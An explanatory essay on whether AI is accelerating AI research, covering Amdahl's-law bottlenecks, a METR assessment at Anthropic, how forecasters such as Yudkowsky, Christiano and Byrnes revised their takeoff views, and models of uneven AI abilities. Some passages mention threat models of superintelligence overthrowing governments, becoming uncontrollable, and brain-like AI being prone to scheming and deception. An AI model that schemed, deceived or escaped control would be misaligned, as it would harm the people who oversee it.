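### What a bottleneck does to the total

Suppose that AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 8 days for the first part and 20 for the second. The total is 28 days, so research as a whole is about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is

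1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI does 80% of the work, research can't become more than five times faster, even if the AI is infinitely fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) uses this limit, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that a few stubborn bottlenecks could keep AI progress from exploding. These bottlenecks may include research judgement, computing power and data from real-world experiments.

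The calculation assumes that the two kinds of work happen one after the other, that the AI's work is as good as the work it replaces, and that each project still needs the same amount of each kind. The 80% is only an illustration. Epoch AI has begun to measure the real share in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, which divides an AI company's work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one.

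People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can work around a bottleneck. When experiments take little effort to set up, a team can try ten mediocre ideas instead of thinking for weeks about which one is best. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a 100-day project 100 times faster, and the team does ten times as much of that work in order to halve the time it spends on judgement. The project then takes 8 days of fast work and 10 days of slow work. That is 5.6 times faster than before, which exceeds the supposed limit of five. AI may also learn to do parts of the slow work, and each part it learns raises the limit.

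This strategy works only while the team has enough chips to run the extra experiments. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that a strict bottleneck would also limit how much code a company can usefully write. If other work takes half the researchers' time and none of it can be skipped, faster coding can at most double the output of code. A larger increase would be evidence that researchers had found a way around the bottleneck, unless much of the code was wasted.

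### A faster year at Anthropic

People and AI do research together, so AI can speed up the work long before it can do a whole project alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of how much this had happened at Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

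Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The claim that progress was "twice as fast" depends on the choice of scale, because distances on that index do.

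Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace:

1. Better models come from better methods and from more computing power for training. AI speeds up only the methods, so these must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting through four to nine times as much work.
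3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough estimate for the current figure is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their gain from AI at about 12 times. By Amdahl's law, even a tenfold gain would require AI to speed up more than 90% of researchers' work. That is hard to reconcile with agents that choose poor experiments and abandon good ideas after a few hours. Either researchers supply the missing judgement in very little time, or they have found ways to need less of it, or the estimate is too high. Staff reports don't show which explanation is right, because people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

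Even if the pace of AI progress really doubled, a single lasting doubling would only fit ten years of progress into five, which is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Cotra calculates that if each improvement raises the pace again, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The public figures compare only one faster year with the period before it, so they can't show whether the pace will keep rising.

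## How AI-risk thinkers changed their minds

By 2025, people who had argued about AI before large language models existed could compare their forecasts with several years of results. They could change their minds about speed (how quickly AI crosses the human range or moves beyond it), generality (whether its abilities arrive together) or danger. Someone who accepts that AI took years to cross the human range can still expect it to become uncontrollable.

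### Yudkowsky's concession

A user on X wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was "completely wrong", and called this the biggest lesson of the last few years. Yudkowsky replied in late summer 2025, soon after winning his Olympiad bet with Christiano, and agreed that he had "underestimated this distance, at least partially out of youthful idealism".

He then qualified the admission, writing that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had offered a clear bet against him, and that he had won it. The distance amounted to less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

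Seven percent of 75 years is five and a quarter years. Yudkowsky didn't explain how he got 7%, but GPT-3 came out 5 years and 2 months before the Olympiad gold, which is 6.9% of 75 years. If the count starts with GPT-4o, in May 2024, the crossing took 14 months, or 1.6%. But a percentage of the field's history is a poor measure of speed, because it shrinks the longer AI spends below the human range. In 2008 Yudkowsky had predicted that the crossing would take weeks or hours. Winning the bet doesn't vindicate that prediction, since he could also have won it if progress had been gradual over years.

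He had already admitted something similar in a four-hour interview in 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. He said that AI was always going to acquire its abilities in some order, but that he had found it easier to picture an AI with all of them than one with only some. GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had imagined. This remark was partly about generality, unlike the 2025 one, which was about speed.

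### The dispute over what he meant

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the 2025 post. He had long considered the chart the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his allies being "super wrong" about AI, and as far as he knew they had "totally failed to publicly reckon with it". The 2023 interview contains a partial reckoning, but it is only a few sentences in a four-hour recording and easy to miss.

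Others had noticed the problem at about the time of that interview. A reader of the LessWrong forum suggested that GPT-2 was roughly at the level of a chimpanzee and that GPT-4, released four years later, was above the level of the village idiot. If the distance from the village idiot to Einstein was much smaller than the distance from the chimpanzee to the village idiot, an AI as able as Einstein should have followed within about a year, which the reader thought very unlikely. Yudkowsky later chose GPT-4o or o1 as the starting point, which would postpone that deadline by a year or more.

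Adam Scholl, another participant in the 2025 discussion, objected that Shlegeris had misread the chart. Scholl thought its point was that we can infer little about how much intelligence is possible from the differences in intelligence we see in everyday life. Nothing that language models have done could refute that. Shlegeris accepted the objection and called his own reading sloppy.

Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that his first interpretation had been right. Yudkowsky had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and he hadn't thought that either of them was discussing intelligence above Einstein's. His concession therefore applies to the claim that AI would cross the human range quickly, not to the claim that there is much room above it. The word "apparently" leaves open whether the models have the general ability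 that their answers suggest. One reader doubted even the "village idiot" description, and asked why anyone should apply it to a program unless the program had the kind of ability that let humans transform the world.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much. One argued that the best language models could barely reason until December 2024, and that two systems won Olympiad gold eight months later. If AI passed Einstein within a couple of years, this reader said, the chart would look very good. Another would have called the rise "damn close to a vertical curve" even if passing Einstein took ten more years.

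Critics replied by quoting the old forecasts, including Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" and Alexander's hard takeoff in a single month. A former employee of Yudkowsky's institute recalled understanding him to mean that within days, weeks or months, AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity. He added that many of the group's other predictions made sense only on that assumption. Ten years is long enough for governments to pass laws and for researchers to study several generations of models, though it may be short compared with the history of life.

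Scholl also argued that the debates about takeoff had mostly concerned AI far more advanced than any existing model. Since AI had not visibly changed world economic growth, he thought takeoff had not begun and nobody had yet had much chance to see how fast it would be. This is a fair defence of the prediction about what happens above the human level, but it doesn't address how long AI took to reach that level, which is what Yudkowsky said he had got wrong.

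### Christiano

Paul Christiano was the best-known advocate of a slower takeoff. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected "merely very powerful" AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, and to transform the world in the meantime.

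By November 2026, Paul Christiano thought superintelligence might be very close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view: unless developers slow down, there is a one in three chance that within a year there will be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. Christiano also gave a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He called for a pause in work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) catch up.

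If that superintelligence arrives, AI will hardly have changed the economy beforehand, by the standards of his essay. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, a rate at which it grows 13% in four years and doubles in about 23. His exact prediction could still come true, because even a superintelligence might need years to build enough factories and robots to double output. But the years of visible transformation he expected before then would not have happened. He now sees a substantial chance of a much more abrupt change than he thought likely in 2018.

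The lost Olympiad bet was an early sign that Christiano had underestimated the pace of progress. Someone who reread part of the 2021 debate judged Christiano's other predictions mildly better than Yudkowsky's, because Christiano had expected a smooth rise in coding ability, and large investment and revenue before human-level AI. The same person found Yudkowsky hard to score because he had mostly avoided confident predictions.

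### Alexander and Cotra

Scott Alexander gave up the narrow-band claim in 2017, before GPT-3 existed, when he redrew his scale of intelligence. He evidently still took a fast takeoff seriously in April 2025, when he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and the world changes radically within months. The scenario may not have been their central forecast. Its speed comes from recursive self-improvement, so it doesn't require human minds to be similar.

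Ajeya Cotra's forecasts have also moved towards faster progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, she and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed a world in which AI runs whole companies. Cotra saw a good chance of getting there in "a short few years", while Narayanan expected gradual change over decades. In March 2026 she wrote that her January forecast for software tasks already seemed much too conservative, and by November her naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year.

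Her 2025 worry also depended on generality. She feared that companies would train a flexible, quick-learning AI almost entirely on simulated environments and their own internal work, and that its skills would transfer to the outside world. Narayanan thought that many skills could only be learned by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which would limit the speed of progress. They agreed that strong transfer from games and code to messier work would be evidence against his view.

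Cotra also asked what Narayanan would conclude if AI companies began letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He replied that this would be strong evidence and would substantially change his views. In his 2026 article with Sayash Kapoor on open-ended research, he still expected bottlenecks to slow AI down.

### Hanson and Bostrom

Neither Robin Hanson nor Nick Bostrom seems to have clearly and publicly withdrawn his earlier forecast since GPT-3, but that doesn't mean either still holds it.

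Hanson had more reason to revise his views, because in 2019 he had said human-level AI was at least a century away. One defender of Yudkowsky's chart argued that Hanson in 2008 would have been surprised by how similar today's leading models are and how little they specialise.

The same defender compared Meta's Llama 4 with the village idiot and GPT-5 with Einstein, because the two models have broadly similar designs and differ mainly in small improvements. The comparison supports the idea that small design changes can produce large differences in ability, but it doesn't show that such changes are quick to find.

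Bostrom had less to revise, because he had never ruled out a slow takeoff. He also measured takeoff from the point where AI reaches human level, which is hard to date when models' abilities are uneven. GPT-6 Astra learns new games with fewer actions than people need, but it is worse than Epoch AI's staff at their own jobs. Someone could conclude that takeoff is well under way or that it hasn't started, depending on which of these abilities they use to judge human-level AI.

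### Did the prediction concern a different kind of AI?

Some thinkers kept the classical theory because they think it describes a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, argued in the 2025 discussion that language models had quickly reached a roughly human level by imitating human text, and that further progress was much harder for them. He reasoned that if they work differently from human minds, their slow progress is weak evidence about an AI that thinks as people do. He still expected such an AI to go from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein much as the chart shows.

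Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that progress had not slowed. METR's time horizons had grown at least as fast since GPT-4 as before it, and performance kept rising steadily as developers used more computing power. Ruthenis answered that this was the wrong comparison, because a single training run takes a network from random weights to roughly human ability within months, but every later gain has needed new research by people. In the classical picture, one training process continues through the human level and far beyond it. AlphaGo Zero did this in Go, but no language model has done it across subjects.

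*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue, contains a version of the opposing argument. It compares models with students:

| Model | Release | Rough school level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Elementary school |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Middle school |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | High school |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undergraduate, in every subject at once |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Graduate school, in every subject at once |

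On this view, AI passed through most of a student's education in less than six years. But the levels describe the quality of a model's writing, and according to the dialogue itself, GPT-4 did very well on a mathematics exam for college applicants but still made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic. People like Ruthenis can accept the whole table and still deny that a model at a student's level understands what the student understands.

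### Byrnes and the brain-like learner

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for AI that might work like it, has developed this position in the most detail. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) estimates that once a brain-like AI does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become a superintelligence. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expects the step to take at most two years. At the low end, a single training run could produce both the first impressive results and superintelligence within the same week.

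Byrnes starts with the cortex, the outer part of the human brain, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. People with this brain design invented farming, science and computers, although evolution had prepared them for none of these. He concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack. An AI with this core could learn new subjects as it needed them. If it knew nothing about cryptocurrency, it could spend a day reading and experimenting, and then understand the subject better than any human expert.

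He also thinks most of the work of building a brain-like AI comes early. A language model gets useful abilities from human text long before it can match an expert, but a brain-like AI would have to build its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero (a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess) did in its games. Any problem that could stop a brain-like AI from becoming superhuman would probably also stop it from reaching the human level. Once developers had solved those problems, they could add more artificial neurons, run the AI faster and make many copies.

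Byrnes therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky about the cause of a fast takeoff. In Bostrom's formula, progress is fast when the effort going into AI is large or when AI is easy to improve. Yudkowsky emphasised how much effort an AI could contribute by redesigning itself. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be so easy to improve that human effort would be enough for a fast takeoff. He argues that by the time an AI excelled at AI research, it would already have the same general ability in every other field, and the critical period would be over.

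His argument doesn't depend on the claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range either. He writes that geniuses "tower over" people of ordinary intelligence, and he lists whatever causes this among the things developers could increase further. His argument does depend on the claim of generality, because he expects one AI design to learn industrial design, robotics and everything else without separate engineering for each.

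Companies spend billions of dollars on AI, so an obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies. But he points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize. He thought the proof might be simple but hard to find. The proof that Alpöge and Claude completed 17 months later runs to 17 million lines, so it is a poor example of a simple idea that everyone had missed.

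Their result is more awkward for what he expected of language models. He thought they would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines and programming software, and would not become autonomous researchers. Claude's five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem is hard to reconcile with that, at least in mathematics. But his main test was whether a language model could found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He predicted that none ever would be able to, and a mathematical proof is little evidence about that.

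Another objection is that developers could combine a brain-like method with imitation of human text. Companies would then sell useful early versions, and progress would be more gradual. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff requires some obstacle that lets an AI do impressive work but keeps it from becoming superhuman for years, and he can't think of one. The most plausible candidate is limited computing power, but he rules it out because he guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He bases this guess largely on his views about which computations the brain performs. If training needs a million times more computing power than he guesses, experiments would be slow and expensive, and the takeoff could be slow too.

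Byrnes's theory is difficult to test in advance. He expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence, so the lack of visible progress doesn't show whether he is right or wrong. In 2025 he guessed that it was probably 5 to 25 years away. His defence keeps the classical theory consistent with the record of language models, but it also means that the theory did not predict them.

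### Shorter and longer forecasts in 2026

According to an advertisement in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate on the intelligence explosion between Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2011 and planned another, with four AI researchers, for October 2026.

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast is one of the main places where AI researchers discuss such forecasts, changed his mind in autumn 2026. In 2025 he had told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030 and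 thought it could happen as early as 2027.

He considered what AI's progress in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics, implied for AI research. He concluded that once AI automates that research, developers will make many years of progress in one. His forecast depends on how closely AI research resembles those fields. Agents have done very well on research with a score to improve and badly on open-ended projects, so the evidence supports his forecast for only part of AI research.

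Patel's revision was mainly about speed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, he repeated his long-standing view that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. He doesn't think today's models are general enough to replace office workers, but he still expects general superhuman AI soon because he thinks AI research will produce the missing abilities.

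Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has long argued for slower timelines, remained more cautious. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he expected AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

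If we treat the explosion and full automation as the same event, Erdil's figures imply an unusual drop in its probability, from about 10 percentage points a year until 2029 to less than 3 points a year from then until 2040. On this view, the present burst of progress may lead to superintelligence very soon, but if it doesn't, the wait could be long. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that society needed a plan in either case.

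### Danger after the revisions

Yudkowsky's concession about speed did not make him less worried. In September 2025, he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He fears AI partly because a mind far more capable than any human would be difficult to control, even if AI took years to become that capable.

The two forecasts are still connected, because the classical writers thought a fast crossing of the human range would leave no time to learn from weaker systems. Researchers have now had several years to study models that are useful but not yet able to take over. This should reduce the danger somewhat if they have learned anything that also applies to more powerful models. Byrnes doubts they have, because he expects brain-like AI to be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models.

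Being wrong about how fast AI would advance can also be a reason to trust someone less about its dangers. Several years before the 2025 concession, one critic argued that Yudkowsky had a record of dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should not give his estimates of AI risk more weight than other researchers'. A defender replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people have a cleaner one only because they never made big claims. That is a good reason to keep reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but it doesn't show that his risk estimates are accurate.

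Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs far outnumbered and outthought them. They gave different weight to the fact that today's models mostly seem nice. The early writers could not have had this evidence, and what it implies for superintelligence doesn't depend on whether AI takes two years or twenty to cross the human range of intelligence.

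## What the cases share and why abilities are uneven

The people who revised or defended the classical theory were trying to explain the same results. The table lists these results as of December 2026, and its last three columns show conditions that might explain them.

| Task | Best AI compared with people | Crossing time | Human examples to learn from | Can a program check the result? | Needs perception or long memory? |
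|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Far above the best | About 49 years | Many | Yes | No |
| Go | Above the best in normal play | Over 30 years | Many, but AlphaGo Zero used none | Yes | No |
| Technical exam questions | Above experts | 29 months from average people to experts | Very many | Yes | Little |
| Forecasting | Level with professionals | Unknown | Many | Only after the event | Little |
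| Mathematics | Solves problems that defeated the best | 6½ years | Many up to contest level | Yes, for formal proofs | Little |
| Self-contained software tasks | Completes about half of week-long tasks | Not complete | Very many | Usually | Some memory |
| Short unfamiliar games | Needs fewer moves than most players | About 9 months from almost no score | None for the test games | Yes | Memory within a game |
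| Reading clocks | Below average people | Not complete | Few varied images | Yes | Perception |
| Freelance and office work | Below professionals | Not complete | Few, since much is unwritten | Rarely | Both |
| Open-ended AI research | Below experienced researchers | Not complete | Many finished papers | Rarely | Long memory |
| Household chores | Far below most adults | Not complete | Few | Partly | Both |

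Wherever AI has passed the experts, a program can check the answers, and the work needs little perception and no memory of earlier jobs. Checkable answers aren't enough on their own, because people still read clocks better than AI does, even though a program can check a clock reading instantly. The conditions also tend to occur together. Office work has few written examples, is hard to check and depends on memory, so any of the three could explain AI's low level there equally well. The cases that break this pattern are therefore the most informative.

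Recent crossings have been much faster than the early ones. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that models have repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level in one to two years. In late 2023, experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and the best model scored 39%. Models overtook the experts about a year later. These intervals cover only the upper part of the human range.

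### Plenty of examples in some subjects, few in others

Models may be good at what their training data cover. If so, they should do well where people have written a lot, as in exam subjects and programming, and badly where people have recorded little, as in household chores. This could also explain why models have trouble reading clocks, since most pictures of watches show 10:10.

Coverage also depends on what developers decide to add. In *Jagged Intelligence*, cussid-huaz repeats a story from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who attributed much of GPT-4's improvement at chess over GPT-3.5 to someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data. If this second-hand story is true, the apparent growth in general ability came largely from one addition to the training text.

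Go is the hardest case for this explanation, since AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and still beat the versions that used them. We could count its games against itself as data, but then the explanation becomes that AI is good at whatever it can practise easily, which requires a way to score each attempt.

### Answers that a program can check

Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for the good ones. Other abilities improve only if they happen to benefit from this training or if the model can imitate people. Mathematics and programming should therefore have improved faster than other abilities when developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily, in 2024.

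Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress from about that time on three of four measures: its general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. All three lean towards mathematics and programming. On the general index, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. A program scores the results, so checkable answers were evidently not enough to produce acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier scores for comparison.

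Clock reading is an even worse fit. Anyone can generate and mark a million clock faces, yet models read clocks badly for years, probably because no developer had much reason to train them for it. Automatic checking makes practice easy, but developers still have to choose to train on the task. By contrast, Ryan Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies are trying very hard to make AI good at AI research. Agents excel at the parts with a score to improve but remain weak at open-ended projects, which are hard to check.

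Training data, checkable answers and developers' choices together explain most of the entries in the table. The remaining abilities depend on transfer, meaning how much training in one domain improves performance in others, and the evidence on transfer conflicts. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu et al. (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on one domain at a time and found that the gains could vanish in domains that require a different kind of reasoning. Huan and colleagues had earlier found much broader gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics.

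It is also hard to say which tasks are checkable. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that a task may look uncheckable partly because of what current models can and can't do. Research, for example, would become easier to check if models learned to judge it reliably. Some checkable tasks also have other advantages. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year, AIs would have time horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A reader replied that such tasks are also easy to divide among many workers, which might explain the success at least as well as easy checking does.

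### Copying people

Thane Ruthenis thought that language models improved quickly by imitating human text, then ran short of good material to imitate. Developers can find plenty of text on the internet for teaching a model to write like an average person, but it is much harder to collect enough examples of brilliant thinking. Progress should therefore slow once a model reaches that average level.

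Greenblatt replied that measured progress had not slowed, and Epoch AI's later figures support him. Ruthenis can answer that the recent gains came from a different and much less efficient kind of training. Toby Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the switch to reinforcement learning cut the information available to a model per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A model trained to predict text gets a correction after every token, whereas a model trained only on whether its final answer to a long problem was right gets at most one bit of information for thousands of tokens.

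Ruthenis may therefore be right that imitation produced ability with unusually few resources. But the more resource-intensive method has so far brought faster progress, and mathematics contradicts his prediction most clearly. Alpöge and Claude completed a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, only sixteen months after AI reached Olympiad gold, which was already far above the ordinary human level. If progress depended on imitating ever rarer examples, it should have been slowest in this period.

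### Knowledge in place of quick learning

Models may also make up for slow learning with enormous knowledge. One participant in the 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's chart tentatively suggested that models cross the human range slowly for this reason, since extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence does.

Suppose, for illustration, that performance equals learning ability multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of the number of words learned. A learner with 100 million words could double its performance by doubling its learning ability. To get the same gain from knowledge alone, it would need 10<sup>16</sup> words, 100 million times as many. On this view, the narrow-band claim could still be true, because a small difference between two brains might separate a genius from a dullard even though AI took years to cover the same range by other means.

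This explanation predicts that models will do worst on unfamiliar tasks, and results in 2025 seemed to support it. Leading models scored under 5% on the second version of the ARC puzzles when it came out, while 62% of people's attempts succeeded, according to figures cited by Margondai and colleagues. The best contest program now scores 91%, though practice on similar puzzles may explain that. The games in the third version are a bigger problem for the explanation, because GPT-6 Astra worked out their rules in fewer moves than people needed.

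Others reject the distinction between intelligence and knowledge. If intelligence is largely knowledge of how to solve problems, then a model that has this knowledge isn't using it to make up for a lack of intelligence. A reader who took this view noted that human infants copy other people's actions far more than chimpanzees do, so imitation may be a large part of what sets humans apart. The reader also noted that some eminent scientists hold foolish opinions outside their own fields, which suggests that human brilliance is less general than the classical theory assumed.

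### People as the yardstick

Models may also seem uneven partly because we compare them with people. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People are uneven too, but a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. If language models were the standard, people would look jagged, since they can fold laundry but can't multiply two long numbers in their heads.

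In a review of 2025 that hsu.cy (2025) quotes, Karpathy contrasted human brains, which evolved for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, with language models, which developers train to imitate text, solve mathematics puzzles and win users' approval. This difference in history is a reason to expect uneven abilities, but it doesn't let us predict where the unevenness will appear. Moravec's paradox is an imperfect guide. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, points out that AI has steadily matched or surpassed people at recognising faces and producing language, which evolution also favoured.

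A different measure of ability would not remove the unevenness within a single skill. In Humanity's First Exam, most models failed one version of a question about spatial relations but rarely failed three others that required the same skill. KataGo can beat a Go champion and then lose to a program that plays normal Go very badly.

### A bridge with uneven spans

The economist Joshua Gans has turned the idea of patchy coverage into mathematics. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes three assumptions:

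- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
- The correct answer, a number, wanders at random along the line. The difference between the answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between them.
- The AI knows the answer at randomly scattered points, on average λ of them per unit of length. In between, it makes the best possible guess, which lies on a straight line between the two nearest known answers.

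For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

σ² = d(X − d)/X

This is zero at the known points, X/4 in the middle of the gap and X/6 on average across it.

Users encounter long gaps more often than the average gap suggests. Gans imagines a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. When the known points are random, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average gap around a user's task is 2/λ. This makes the average squared error 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would imply.

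Gans treats a larger AI model as one with more known points. Doubling the number of points shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Random gaps also keep the same relative spread, because their standard deviation always equals their average. The AI therefore improves everywhere on average, but its relative unevenness stays the same.

An AI can stay just as uneven in Gans's sense while people lose their advantage at almost every task. Suppose a person beats the AI only in gaps longer than a fixed length g, three times the original average. The probability that a task falls in such a gap is (1 + λg)e<sup>−λg</sup>. It starts at 20%, drops to 1.7% when the number of known points doubles, and drops to 0.008% when it doubles again.

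The derivation also shows why it helps to know where the gaps are. Users who can't see them should rely on the AI only if they can tolerate a squared error of at least 1/(3λ), while those who can see them benefit from even a poor AI by using it only near the known points. In practice, models have been bad at signalling where their gaps are. A 2024 study cited by Margondai and colleagues found that language models mostly stated a confidence of 80–100% whether or not they were right.

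Random gaps can't explain why so many AI models share the same weaknesses. Gans notes that known points could be sparser in some regions, which would create lasting weak spots, but Gans's model doesn't predict which regions.

### Training as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to explain which abilities lose out. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the penalty for errors. A step improves an ability to the extent that its direction overlaps with the one that would improve that ability most. Shu and Wei divide each ability's overlap by the sum of all the overlaps, so that the shares add up to 1. Multiplying the shares by the size of each step and adding up over the whole of training gives a total W<sub>i</sub> for each ability, with

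W<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>m</sub> = B

where B is the training budget.

They assume that no step harms any of the abilities and that each unit of W produces a gain of between α and β. The gains then add up to at most about βB, so a larger share for one ability leaves less for the rest. With a budget of 100 and a gain of 1 per unit, if 80 goes to mathematics, only 20 is left for reading clocks. An ability that hardly affects the penalty gets almost none of the budget, however useful it is to people. Developers can raise its share by adding a separate reward for it.

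Shu and Wei also claim to prove that uneven shares lead to uneven gains, apart from small errors. Their proof works if α and β are equal but not in general. Suppose mathematics gets twice as much of the budget as clock reading, but clock reading gets its share during a phase of training when each unit produces twice the gain. The two gains are then the same.

The assumption that no step does harm is doubtful too, since a model that Huan and colleagues trained to imitate mathematics solutions got much worse at conversation. Shu and Wei allow for this in a later part of the theory, based on the angle between the directions that improve two abilities. Training one ability helps the other if the directions are similar and harms it if they are opposed. They ran no experiments, but they make testable predictions, including that a model's unevenness early in training should predict its final unevenness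 better than the model's size does.

A small experiment supports the idea that training develops only what the objective requires. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on sequences of boards, each with four numbers spread over five slots. The networks had to predict the next board's type, which depended on the total in the first slot and on a switch that earlier boards had turned on or off. A simple classifier applied to the networks' internal activity identified the first slot's total 97–98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time.

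Even the useful total was unreliable near the values that separate one type of board from another. The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences the error was as large as mistaking "on" for "off". Large models may behave differently. If they don't, this would help explain how a model can do expert work with a patchy grasp of the simpler skills that work depends on.

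### Bottlenecks and sudden repairs

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who introduced the term "jagged frontier", expects weaknesses to keep limiting what AI can do. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, he argues that a system is only as functional as its worst components. In one study, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical research, in two days instead of about twelve work-years. But it couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to take part, even though this limitation accounted for less than 1% of the errors. Other bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to recruit patients for a drug trial, have nothing to do with ability.

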